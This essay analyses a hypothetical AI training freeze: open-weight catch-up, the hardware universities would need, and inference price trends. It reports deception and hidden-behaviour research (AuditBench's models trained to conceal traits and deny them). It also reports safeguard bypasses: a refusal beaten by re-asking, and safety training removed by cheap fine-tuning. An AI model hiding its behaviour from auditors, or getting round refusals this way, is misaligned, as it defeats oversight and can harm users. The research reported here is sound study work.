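Open-weight models would catch up soonest if the leading American companies stopped training and everyone else carried on. Chinese developers would continue their training runs and research, and could probably still reach American models through an API. They might catch up faster than the trend suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, but Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026 and claimed comparable performance.

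The frontier would then stand still only until a Chinese company passed it, which would put American companies under heavy pressure to resume training.

Outside researchers would benefit only if those companies kept publishing their best weights, which they mostly still did in late 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* listed K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and models from Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba among the leaders. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls K3.1 Pro the company's most capable open-weight model of its size class, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes it as Moonshot's flagship.

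Developers are becoming more careful about how they release models. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for almost two weeks before it published the weights. Before the release, it also reduced the hacking material in the model's training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). In August, Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments, but three months later anyone could download it.

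A developer may also stop publishing its weights as its position changes. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1-405B and Llama 4 Maverick, but offered Muse Spark, its main model of April 2026, only through its own service. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, but later published the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

Publishing weights helps a company that is behind win users and attention. A company with the best model could charge for exclusive access instead, and its government might object to giving the model away. So Chinese developers seem likely to keep releasing weights while they are catching up, but less likely to once they lead. Even if they stopped, researchers would have gained a lot, because a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

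### If everyone stopped at the same limit

A freeze that covered every country could still let open-weight models catch up, depending on how governments defined the limit.

If the limit were the capability of the best existing model, trailing developers could legally train until they reached it. Progress would probably slow near the limit because no one can predict exactly how capable a model will turn out to be, so a cautious developer would stop short or wait for a regulator's permission. Governments might also set the limit below the level of existing models if they thought the best ones were already too dangerous.

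Depending on where it is set, a compute limit could rule out catching up or hardly affect it. The loosest threshold in *How to Catch a GPU*, 10²⁷ FLOP, is about 15 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 and would allow trailing developers plenty of compute. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose would have prevented the training of Kimi K2.5, which took nearly six times as much, and GPT-5, which took about 66 times as much. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a run at that limit would match GPT-5 almost four years after GPT-5's release. Matching GPT-5 could take longer, because Scher and colleagues would also ban much of the research that makes training more efficient, and it would still leave the model 24 points below Fable 5.2.

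Developers might get around a compute limit by improving existing models. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that "scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". The company started from the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to later training. DeepSeek improved V4 Flash in a similar way.

If a compute limit counted only new training, not the original run, developers could keep doing this with any large model whose weights were available when the freeze began. University groups could too, although a model the size of K3.1 Pro needs far more hardware than most of them own. No one knows how far post-training can take a fixed base model. Improvements would probably shrink over time, so the pace of 14 points a year would be hard to sustain.

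### If governments also banned the release of weights

Governments would need a separate rule, beyond a training limit, to keep frontier weights from becoming public, and they have done little about this so far. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models reportedly doesn't cover open-source ones.

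If governments barred the release of any model within ten points of the frontier, open-weight models would improve until they reached that limit, leaving outside researchers ten points behind for as long as the freeze lasted. Trailing developers could still catch up in private, but researchers would have to use those models on the developers' terms. If companies expected such a ban, some might publish their best weights before it took effect.

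A required delay would harm research less. If developers had to wait a year after a closed model's launch before publishing weights of similar ability, the last such wait would eventually end during a freeze, because no newer closed model would start another.

The research case for open release is strong. AISI points out that people can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI's Model Transparency team does some safety research that requires access to model weights. Interpretability researchers outside the companies have almost nothing to work on except open-weight models, so a ban would leave them studying models well below the frontier.

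The strongest argument against releasing open weights is the risk of misuse. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can often train away its refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers got past this without retraining the model, by asking again a few times.

There is already some evidence of what attackers could do. Firefox's developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to write working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Axios reports that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August.

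Open-weight models can help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos's objection seems right for organizations that are slow to install updates, but less so for a company like Hugging Face.

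A freeze would change this argument in two ways. AISI describes the capability lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. If open-weight models caught up with a frozen frontier, defenders would permanently lose that head start. But the threat would grow more slowly, and defenders could spend the freeze fixing the flaws that existing models can find. Temporarily delaying the release of weights would give them time to do that without keeping researchers behind the frontier permanently. Such a delay would be harder to justify for skills such as designing biological weapons, where no software update can remove the weakness.

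Moonshot's approach to K3.1 Pro may be a workable compromise for some of these skills. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data and publish everything else. Someone with enough data and computing power could still try to train the missing skill back in. Researchers who study hacking would have a weaker model to work with, but most others would lose little.

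## What could outside researchers do with frontier-level weights?

If an open-weight model reached the frozen frontier, outside researchers could inspect it, retrain it and keep it for as long as they liked. The main obstacle would be hardware, because a model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least one or two expensive servers. Some universities have such servers, but few research groups have exclusive use of them. Findings about the open model also might not hold for Claude or ChatGPT.

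### Reading, altering and retraining a model

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can record its activations, change them partway through an answer and see what happens.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) used this to test small open-weight models for bias. In one task, the model judged whether a loan applicant was a bad credit risk. The usual black-box test changes the applicant's stated gender and compares the answers. Cyberey and colleagues instead hid the applicant's gender and found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to gender. They then moved the activations along that direction in small steps, from masculine to feminine, and measured how much the answer changed.

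With Llama-3.1-8B, the black-box test showed a gender difference of less than 1%, while the white-box test showed 5%. The largest gap came from Saul-7B, a legal model, in a mock criminal trial, where the black-box test showed a racial difference in convictions of about 2.5% and the white-box test showed about 20%. The 20% figure is unstable, since it fell below 5% when the researchers derived the direction for race from different data. But the black-box results were even less stable, and sometimes reversed when the researchers stated a defendant's race outright instead of implying it through dialect.

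Weights also let researchers give a model a trait on purpose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for uncovering behavior that a model hides, which requires models whose hidden behavior is already known. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Some copies learned the behavior from sample chats and others from made-up documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to admit to it, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviors with two ways of teaching them and two ways of preventing admissions produced 56 models.

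An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its secret. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58% with the best extra tool, which used another AI model to write many openings of raw text for the investigated model to continue. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models, but not those that had learned from chats. One of these tools, which pushed the activations toward honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

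Although a black-box tool did best, the researchers needed weights to build the 56 models and release them for others to test. They might have done some of the training through a company's fine-tuning service, but only if the company let customers train its model to keep secrets. The best tool also relied on raw text, which many commercial chat services don't accept.

Researchers can also remove traits. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 worth of computing. The same method could give evaluators a model that doesn't refuse, which they would otherwise have to get from the developer.

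Researchers can also keep a downloaded copy unchanged and use it without asking a company each time, although a license can still limit what they do with it. K3's license requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). This shouldn't affect a university group that only studies the model.

### How much hardware would it take?

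The model card in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* confirms that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. K3 stores most of them at 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes = 1.4 terabytes (TB)

AI servers commonly hold eight chips. If each chip has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, two servers have 1.28 TB between them, which is too little to hold the model. The published files take up 1.56 TB, more than they would at 4 bits per parameter, because some parts of the model use more than that, as the cloud company Spheron explains. Just loading the files would take twenty 80 GB chips.

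K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. This saves a lot of computation, but in a normal setup it saves no chip memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. In a deployment report on Hugging Face, a user ran K3 on two servers, each with eight of Nvidia's 141 GB H200 chips. The weights took up about 103 GB of each chip's memory. The working memory could hold about 309,000 tokens, less than a third of the longest text K3 can handle. The system produced about 17 tokens a second for one request and 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests, which was slow but good enough for many experiments. K3 can also run on a single server with eight of the newer B300 chips.

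Retraining all of K3 would be far harder. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 45 TB for K3, enough to fill about 560 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this by training a small add-on and leaving Llama's weights unchanged. They also used a much smaller model, Llama 3.3 70B, which takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and fits on two 80 GB chips. Training an add-on for K3 would need somewhat more hardware than running K3, but far less than full retraining.

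A strict treaty could complicate even running K3. Scher and colleagues propose moving any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, which is too little to hold K3, so a university using H100s would have to exceed the limit. Sixteen H200s have enough memory and about the same computing speed as 16 H100s, so they would be right at the limit.

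### Could a university run it?

University researchers have worked with less hardware than companies for years. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that academic labs' share of notable models using unusually large amounts of compute for their time fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In papers from a leading 2021 conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Academics turned increasingly to open models that companies had already trained.

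More recent figures suggest that most projects still use too few chips for K3. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 2025 papers that reported a chip count, only 11.7% used nine or more. The most common chip was the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, and the median paper's hardware was about as powerful as four of them. These figures include industry papers, which tend to report more hardware. But about half of the 2025 papers gave no usable figure, and papers report the hardware a project used, which may be less than its university owns.

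A whole university often has enough chips to run K3. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 graphics chips per 1,000 active users, mainly A100s. K3 and its working memory would need 24 A100s with 80 GB each, in three eight-chip servers, which is the average share of about 68 users. The richest institutions could spare the chips more easily. Harvard's Kempner Institute announced that it was adding 424 H200s to its cluster, enough to run 26 copies of K3 on two servers each. UT Austin announced in *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* that more than 1,000 of its new chips will go to a center for generative AI.

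A large research university could probably run K3 if it made that a priority, but a typical research group could not do so alone. A freeze should gradually make this easier, because universities could buy newer chips while the best models stopped getting more capable.

Researchers without such hardware could still do valuable work on smaller models. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of all the computing power in each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Citations are a crude measure, though, and they leave out studies that researchers never attempted because they lacked the hardware.

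### Renting, hosting and public computing

A researcher who rents chips from a cloud company and loads the weights has the same white-box access as one who owns the chips. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, sixteen H200s would cost about $1,150 a day. That is affordable for a two-week experiment but expensive for a doctoral project that needs the model for three years.

For researchers who need only a model's answers, third-party hosting is much cheaper than renting servers. When Moonshot released K3's weights in July, Willison found seven companies already selling access, mostly at $15 per million tokens of output. Two rented servers running at the speed in the Hugging Face report would produce about 12.7 million tokens a day. Buying that much output at $15 per million tokens would cost about $190, plus a charge for input.

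But ordinary commercial hosts give only black-box access, as NDIF's *Get Started* points out, and they set their own terms. Databricks, for example, forbids customers from using its hosted Kimi models, or the models' output, to build or improve a competing AI system. Researchers who dislike one host's terms can at least try another, an option they don't have when only the developer and its partners offer a model.

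Public computing can preserve white-box access if researchers receive chips rather than only API credits. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, to which OpenAI and Microsoft contributed, offers both. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* describes the pilot as suitable for training jobs that need hundreds of A100s or H100s, so it can easily handle K3. Researchers can load any open weights onto chips like these, but API credits give them no more access than other customers have.

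*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The National Science Foundation has since awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run it permanently. That money mainly pays for coordination, a website and user support, so NAIRR will still depend on government agencies, universities and companies for chips.

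The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free public service, comes closest to what interpretability researchers need. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A researcher sends NDIF code that specifies which activations to read or change, and NDIF runs it on a model that is already loaded. Many people can share one copy of the model, so no group has to pay for a whole server that sits idle most of the time.

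However, the largest model in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1-405B, which dates from 2024 and is about a seventh of K3's size. NDIF uses NAIRR resources and a cluster called DeltaAI, which has 608 chips according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. K3 might need about 20 of those chips, or 3%. NDIF would have to adapt its software to K3, but the hardware to run a shared white-box copy of a frontier-level model already exists.

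| Option | White-box access? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| University's own chips | Yes | Few groups control enough of them |
| Rented chips | Yes | About $1,150 a day for K3, at the assumed price |
| Third-party hosting | Usually not | The host's terms apply |
| NAIRR chip time | Yes | Researchers must apply for a limited supply |
| NAIRR API credits | No | The model company's terms apply |
| NDIF | Yes | The largest listed model is far below the frontier |

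### What would stay hidden?

Studying the weights of another model that matched Claude's abilities would not show researchers how Claude works. Two models can get the same score through different internal processes, and one might deceive its users when the other doesn't. Anthropic would still decide who could inspect Claude's weights.

Researchers wouldn't fully understand the open model's origins either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which favors open release, acknowledges that nobody can reproduce a model's training from the weights alone. Researchers would also need the data and the training code. If they found that K3 favored one political party, they could locate the preference in its activations and perhaps remove it, but they might never learn which data or training step had caused it.

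A closed model's safeguards are partly separate from its weights. When Fable 5 blocks a question about genetics, a classifier has usually made the decision, and researchers can't learn how often that classifier is wrong by studying K3. Usage records would also stay with the companies. A sociologist can't use any model's weights to find out how many people ask ChatGPT for medical advice and whether they follow it.

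### Do findings carry over to closed models?

There is little direct evidence on whether white-box findings carry over to closed models, because outsiders lack the access needed to check. Indirect evidence suggests that methods and general weaknesses carry over better than measurements.

Measured rates of bad behavior can differ greatly between closed and open-weight models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 26 closed models with 46 open-weight ones. The median rate of safety violations was 23.7% for the closed models and 72.8% for the open-weight ones. Age and size may explain part of the gap, since an old closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a rate of 93.3%. Even so, using the open-weight median to estimate the closed one would have given a figure three times too high. A freeze could let open-weight models match closed ones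 in ability, but their developers might still give them less safety training.

Some weaknesses appear in both open and closed models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service, much as others had done with open weights. Outsiders may find it harder to repeat such checks now that OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning.

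AuditBench also gives a reason for caution about methods. The raw-text tool uncovered the secret in 86.6% of investigations of models that had learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It helped much less with models that had learned from chats, and hardly at all if those models also had the stronger training. If a change in training can make that much difference among models that all came from the same Llama model, researchers can't assume a tool that works on K3 will work on Claude, whose training is largely secret.

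Outside researchers could still use open models to decide what to test on closed ones. Suppose they altered K3's activations and found that a certain kind of instruction made it hide its mistakes. They could give Claude the same instruction through the API and see whether it also hid its mistakes. If it did, only someone with access to Claude's activations could check whether the cause was the same, so the researchers would need help from Anthropic or an evaluator with white-box access.

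## Would a fixed level of capability get cheaper to use?

A fixed level of capability would probably get cheaper to use, as long as developers could still train smaller models. If only frontier training stopped, the price of today's best performance would probably fall several-fold a year at first and more slowly later. If all training stopped, prices might fall only about as fast as chips get cheaper, or hardly at all if sellers kept the savings.

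Companies charge for API access by the token, with one rate for the text a user sends and a higher one for the text the model writes. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens when OpenAI announced it in June 2026 (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which anyone can buy a given level of performance from any model at a given time.

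The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents learn from experience in unfamiliar environments. Kimi K3 outperformed Claude Sonnet 5 on this benchmark at a lower overall cost, even though K3's token prices were higher. K3 used about 560,000 tokens per attempt, compared with about 730,000 for Sonnet 5.

People who use a model as a research tool benefit when the price of a fixed level of capability falls, because they can switch to the cheapest model that does the job. But someone who studies how Claude deceives its users has to pay Anthropic's price for Claude, even if another model gets the same scores at a tenth of the price.

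### How fast have prices fallen?

In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks. Prices had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat its score for 12 cents per million. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

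Those figures track the price per token, so they don't account for newer reasoning models writing far more tokens before they answer. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gave this as one reason not to rely on the earlier work. Another was that developers may have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks. It estimated that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

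Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) reached the same range in *The Price of Progress*. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. Their largest dataset had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They then fitted an equation of this form:

log(cost of the benchmark) = *a* + *b* × performance + *c* × time

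The coefficient *c* measures how fast the cost of a fixed level of performance changes. Among models that offered a better score or a lower cost than earlier ones, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval: 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). It fell by a factor of 4.7 a year on a software benchmark, but with only 13 data points, the interval was wide enough to include no fall.

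Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. Any cloud company can host an open-weight model, so they assumed that competition already keeps its price close to the cost of running it. Among open-weight models, costs fell 4.6 times a year on the science questions and 4.7 times on mathematics. Chips of a given performance got about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. That leaves about 3 times a year for better algorithms. The science result breaks down roughly as follows:

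5.3 ≈ 1.2 (competition) × 1.4 (chips) × 3.2 (algorithms)

On mathematics, the same calculation gives about 2.5 for competition and 3.3 for algorithms. "Algorithms" here covers better software for running an existing model, as well as better training data, new model designs and distillation, which all require training a new model. The effect of a complete training stop depends on how much each group contributes, and no one has published a reliable split.

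The 2026 estimates vary even more. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In their most striking example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series cost 30 cents per science question in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents. The dates suggest they used Luna's price after OpenAI cut it by 80% in late July. If so, a factor of five in the 725-fold drop came from a discount on an unchanged model.

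Other researchers have looked at the whole market instead of the cheapest models. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu, an Oxford researcher, matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7. The estimate is uncertain, partly because some benchmarks may have leaked into training data. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and Xu studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models, and found a fall of about 70% a year, or a factor of 3.3.

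| Source | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Token price of the cheapest model that reaches a score | 9 to 900 times |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score, counting all tokens used | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Token prices on one marketplace, adjusted for quality | 3.3 times |
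| Zhu | List prices across the market, adjusted for quality | 1.7 times |
| Zhu | List price of the same model over time | 1.07 times |

A researcher who looks for the cheapest adequate model should see costs fall faster than Zhu's 1.7 times. But the higher figures rely on benchmarks, where small, cheap models tend to look better than they do in practice. A fall of about 5 times a year seems a reasonable guess for routine work, and I would put less weight on the figure of 13.

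Prices haven't fallen steadily. Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026, and Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) mentions price rises early in the year. DeepSeek then cut the price of V4-Pro by 75% in May, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the three largest AI companies all cut prices within weeks of each other that summer. By September, the effective price that firms paid for tokens was 41% lower than in March, according to data from the payments company Ramp in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026).

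### Which causes would survive a training stop?

The price of using a fixed level of capability falls because chips get cheaper, serving software improves, profit margins shrink, and newly trained small models match older large ones. All four trends would continue if only frontier training stopped, but a halt to all training would end the supply of new small models.

Serving software runs a model for many users at once. In one technique, speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than having the large model generate them one at a time. Engineers can also compress the model's working memory. Neither technique changes what the large model can do, so this work could continue during a training freeze, and existing AI models might help with it. *InferenceBench* (2026) measures how well AI agents can speed up serving software.

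Developers can make new models cheaper to use by training a small model on a large one's reasoning, which is called distillation, and by training models to reason more briefly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI explains that the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

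| Cause | If only frontier training stopped | If all training stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | Continues | Continues, unless chipmakers invest less |
| Better serving software | Continues | Continues |
| Thinner margins | Continues as new small and open-weight models compete | Depends on competition between existing models |
| New small models | Continues, probably with shrinking gains | Stops |

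These effects are inferences, and the details of a freeze could change them. For example, a research ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose could cover some of the methods that improve small models.

### If only frontier training stopped

Researchers who always want the best model have so far faced rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the record score on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-setting models were larger or reasoned for longer. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but showed no clear trend for flagship models.

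A freeze would hold the frontier at a fixed level of capability, so researchers could wait for smaller models to match the best existing one instead of moving to a more expensive model each year. The price might fall especially fast at first. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance initially falls at a rate of a factor of 75 a year, slowing to a factor of 4.7 a year after two years. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level before competition and better technology remove it. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern: prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest science scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest.

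The early fall in price might be slower if frontier training stopped. Part of that fall has come from companies replacing their own best models and selling the previous level of performance for less. If no better model were coming, the company that owned the best one would want to protect its price for longer.

A capable model probably also has a minimum size. Epoch AI expects that below some number of parameters, a model can't do general agentic work well, however its developer distills it. It also notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. A small model might therefore match Fable 5.2 on a science exam long before it could replace Fable 5.2 in a week-long research project.

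### If all training stopped

A complete stop would remove what seems to be the main source of falling prices. Zhu found that the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year, and that all of the fall in quality-adjusted prices came from more capable models entering at similar prices. Half of that fall occurred in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini arrived. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that prices of existing models didn't fall on average. The posted price of a closed model changed in only 4.8% of the months in their data.

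Companies might price their models differently if they couldn't release new ones. Until now, they have had little to gain from discounting an old model. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from other companies, and price competition accounted for almost none of the loss. In a freeze, customers would have no new models to switch to. A company could keep its customers without lowering its price, or it could lower its price to win customers from rivals, since it could no longer attract them with a better model.

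Companies sometimes cut the price of an unchanged model. OpenAI announced Luna on June 26, 2026, and cut its price by 80% on July 30. According to Woolf, DeepSeek V4-Pro would have been better value than Luna without the cut. OpenAI also cut the price of its mid-tier model, Terra, but only by 20%. Competition was strongest among cheap models, where customers have many alternatives.

Prices would probably fall least for researchers who need the best models, because those models have fewer rivals. If all training stopped in late 2026, open-weight models would remain several points behind, and one or two companies would own the best models for as long as the freeze lasted. Independent hosts could offer frontier-level performance and undercut the closed companies if open-weight models caught up during the freeze, but catching up requires training.

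### Would freed chips make inference cheaper?

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI already uses 40% of its compute for inference. Moving all its other chips to inference would therefore increase its inference capacity about 2.5-fold. Even if prices fell in proportion, the reduction would happen only once. A steady fivefold yearly decline produces the same reduction in about seven months.

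Demand could also absorb the new capacity. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew more than 13,000-fold between February 2024 and October 2026, when it reached 164 trillion tokens, according to Zhang and colleagues. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* attributes this kind of growth partly to the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more in total on something as it gets cheaper. If demand only tripled each year, it would use up a 2.5-fold increase in capacity in ten months. Demand might grow more slowly in a freeze, because new abilities would no longer attract new customers.

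Some investors already doubt that demand will keep up. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) connects those doubts to the recent fall in token prices. If the investors are right, a freeze would add to a glut of chips, and a company with large compute commitments, such as Anthropic, might cut prices to keep its chips in use.

But the same commitments could push prices up wherever a company has no close competitor. Investors have also covered some of the industry's losses, as one commenter on Roodman and Bye's article points out, so today's prices may be partly subsidized. Investors who no longer expected a better model might want profits sooner. Some sellers also have little room to lower prices. An industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity used to generate the tokens.

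Chips freed from training seem more likely to relieve shortages than to keep prices falling for long. Outside researchers could still benefit, because a company with spare capacity can raise usage limits or give away more credits at little cost.

### What would a study cost after two years?

Suppose a study costs $20,000 at today's prices and needs the same level of performance and the same amount of work in two years.

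| Fall per year | When it might apply | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Only frontier training stops and recent trends continue at the fast end | $2,000 | $200 |
| 5 times | Only frontier training stops and recent trends continue at the slow end | $4,000 | $800 |
| 1.5 times | All training stops, but sellers pass on savings from chips and software | $13,300 | $8,900 |
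| 1.07 times | Researchers need one particular closed model and its price behaves as before | $18,600 | $17,400 |

If prices fell fivefold each year, a doctoral student could pay for the whole study with the usual $1,000 research credit after two years. If they fell by a factor of 1.5 each year, the credit would cover about a ninth of the study by then.

The last row matters most for safety researchers. Those studying Claude itself can't substitute a cheaper model that gets the same scores, so most of the fall in the price of a fixed level of capability wouldn't help them. They would benefit more if they studied an open-weight model, because they could move to the cheapest host or wait for cheaper chips.

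### Why studies can get more expensive as tokens get cheaper

The calculation above assumes that the study stays the same, but AI research has been moving toward longer tasks. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the better score costs ten times what the old one did.

Agents use many tokens because they work in steps, and at each step the software usually sends the model everything that has happened so far. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to that history. Over 10 steps, the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens. Over 100 steps, it reads about 5 million, or 92 times as many. At Sol's launch price of $5 per million input tokens, the cost would rise from 28 cents to about $25. Companies reduce this cost by storing text the model has already read and charging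 less to reuse it. For Sol, OpenAI charged a tenth of the normal input price for reused text, which would bring the 100-step task down to about $3, not counting what the model writes.

An agent's token use is also hard to predict. *ACEM* (2026), a study of the cost of software agents, cites evidence that the same model can use up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a task as on another, and that using more tokens doesn't reliably lead to success. Researchers who want a reliable average therefore have to pay for many attempts, some of them very expensive.

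In two 2026 studies, the cost of evaluating an AI agent varied widely by model. *EEGAgentBench* has agents analyze recordings of brain activity in 1,072 tasks, and the estimated cost of one complete run ranged from $15 to $2,397 across 19 models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score on the study's cost-performance frontier, 0.631, and cost $724. MiniMax-M3 scored 0.530 for $94. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.463. For InferenceBench, evaluating a new agent takes 12 runs and costs between about $70 and $1,650, depending on the model. Renting the chips for those runs adds about $48.

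A single run with a leading model can use most of a $1,000 credit, or exceed it, before researchers repeat anything. Gundlach and colleagues found that benchmarking costs had stayed flat or risen overall despite falling prices, and warned that this burdened small academic groups.

A freeze would remove one cause of these rising costs, since no new model would raise the standard for studies to meet. But it could strengthen another, because companies and their customers could still get better results by letting existing models reason for longer or make more attempts. Academics who wanted to study AI at its strongest would then have to pay for the extra inference.

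### How do research credits compare with company use?

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). At that rate, the usual $1,000 credit for outside researchers would last less than half a day, and Anthropic's largest science award, $50,000, would last about three weeks. OpenAI's heaviest users went through as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The $1,000 credit would cover about 4% of a day at that level.

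The comparison exaggerates the difference in some ways. List prices include a profit margin, so this inference costs OpenAI less than $2,400. Its researchers also use agents to write code and run experiments all day, while an outsider testing how a model answers 500 questions may need only a few dollars' worth of tokens. But an academic working the way OpenAI's researchers do would need about $600,000 a year at list prices, assuming 250 working days.

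If inference prices fell fivefold each year, then after two years $1,000 in credits would buy what costs $25,000 today, or about ten days of use at the median OpenAI researcher's current rate. The same credits would buy about six weeks of use if prices fell tenfold each year, and a little less than one day if they fell 1.5-fold.

Outside researchers could use more AI than before, but they might not catch up with company staff. OpenAI's own inference would get cheaper too, and a training stop would free up chips for its researchers. If they responded by running ten times as many agents, outsiders would still have less AI to use, even with access to the same model. Outsiders could narrow the gap only if companies also shared more of their capacity, or if public computing programs provided more capacity for running open-weight models.

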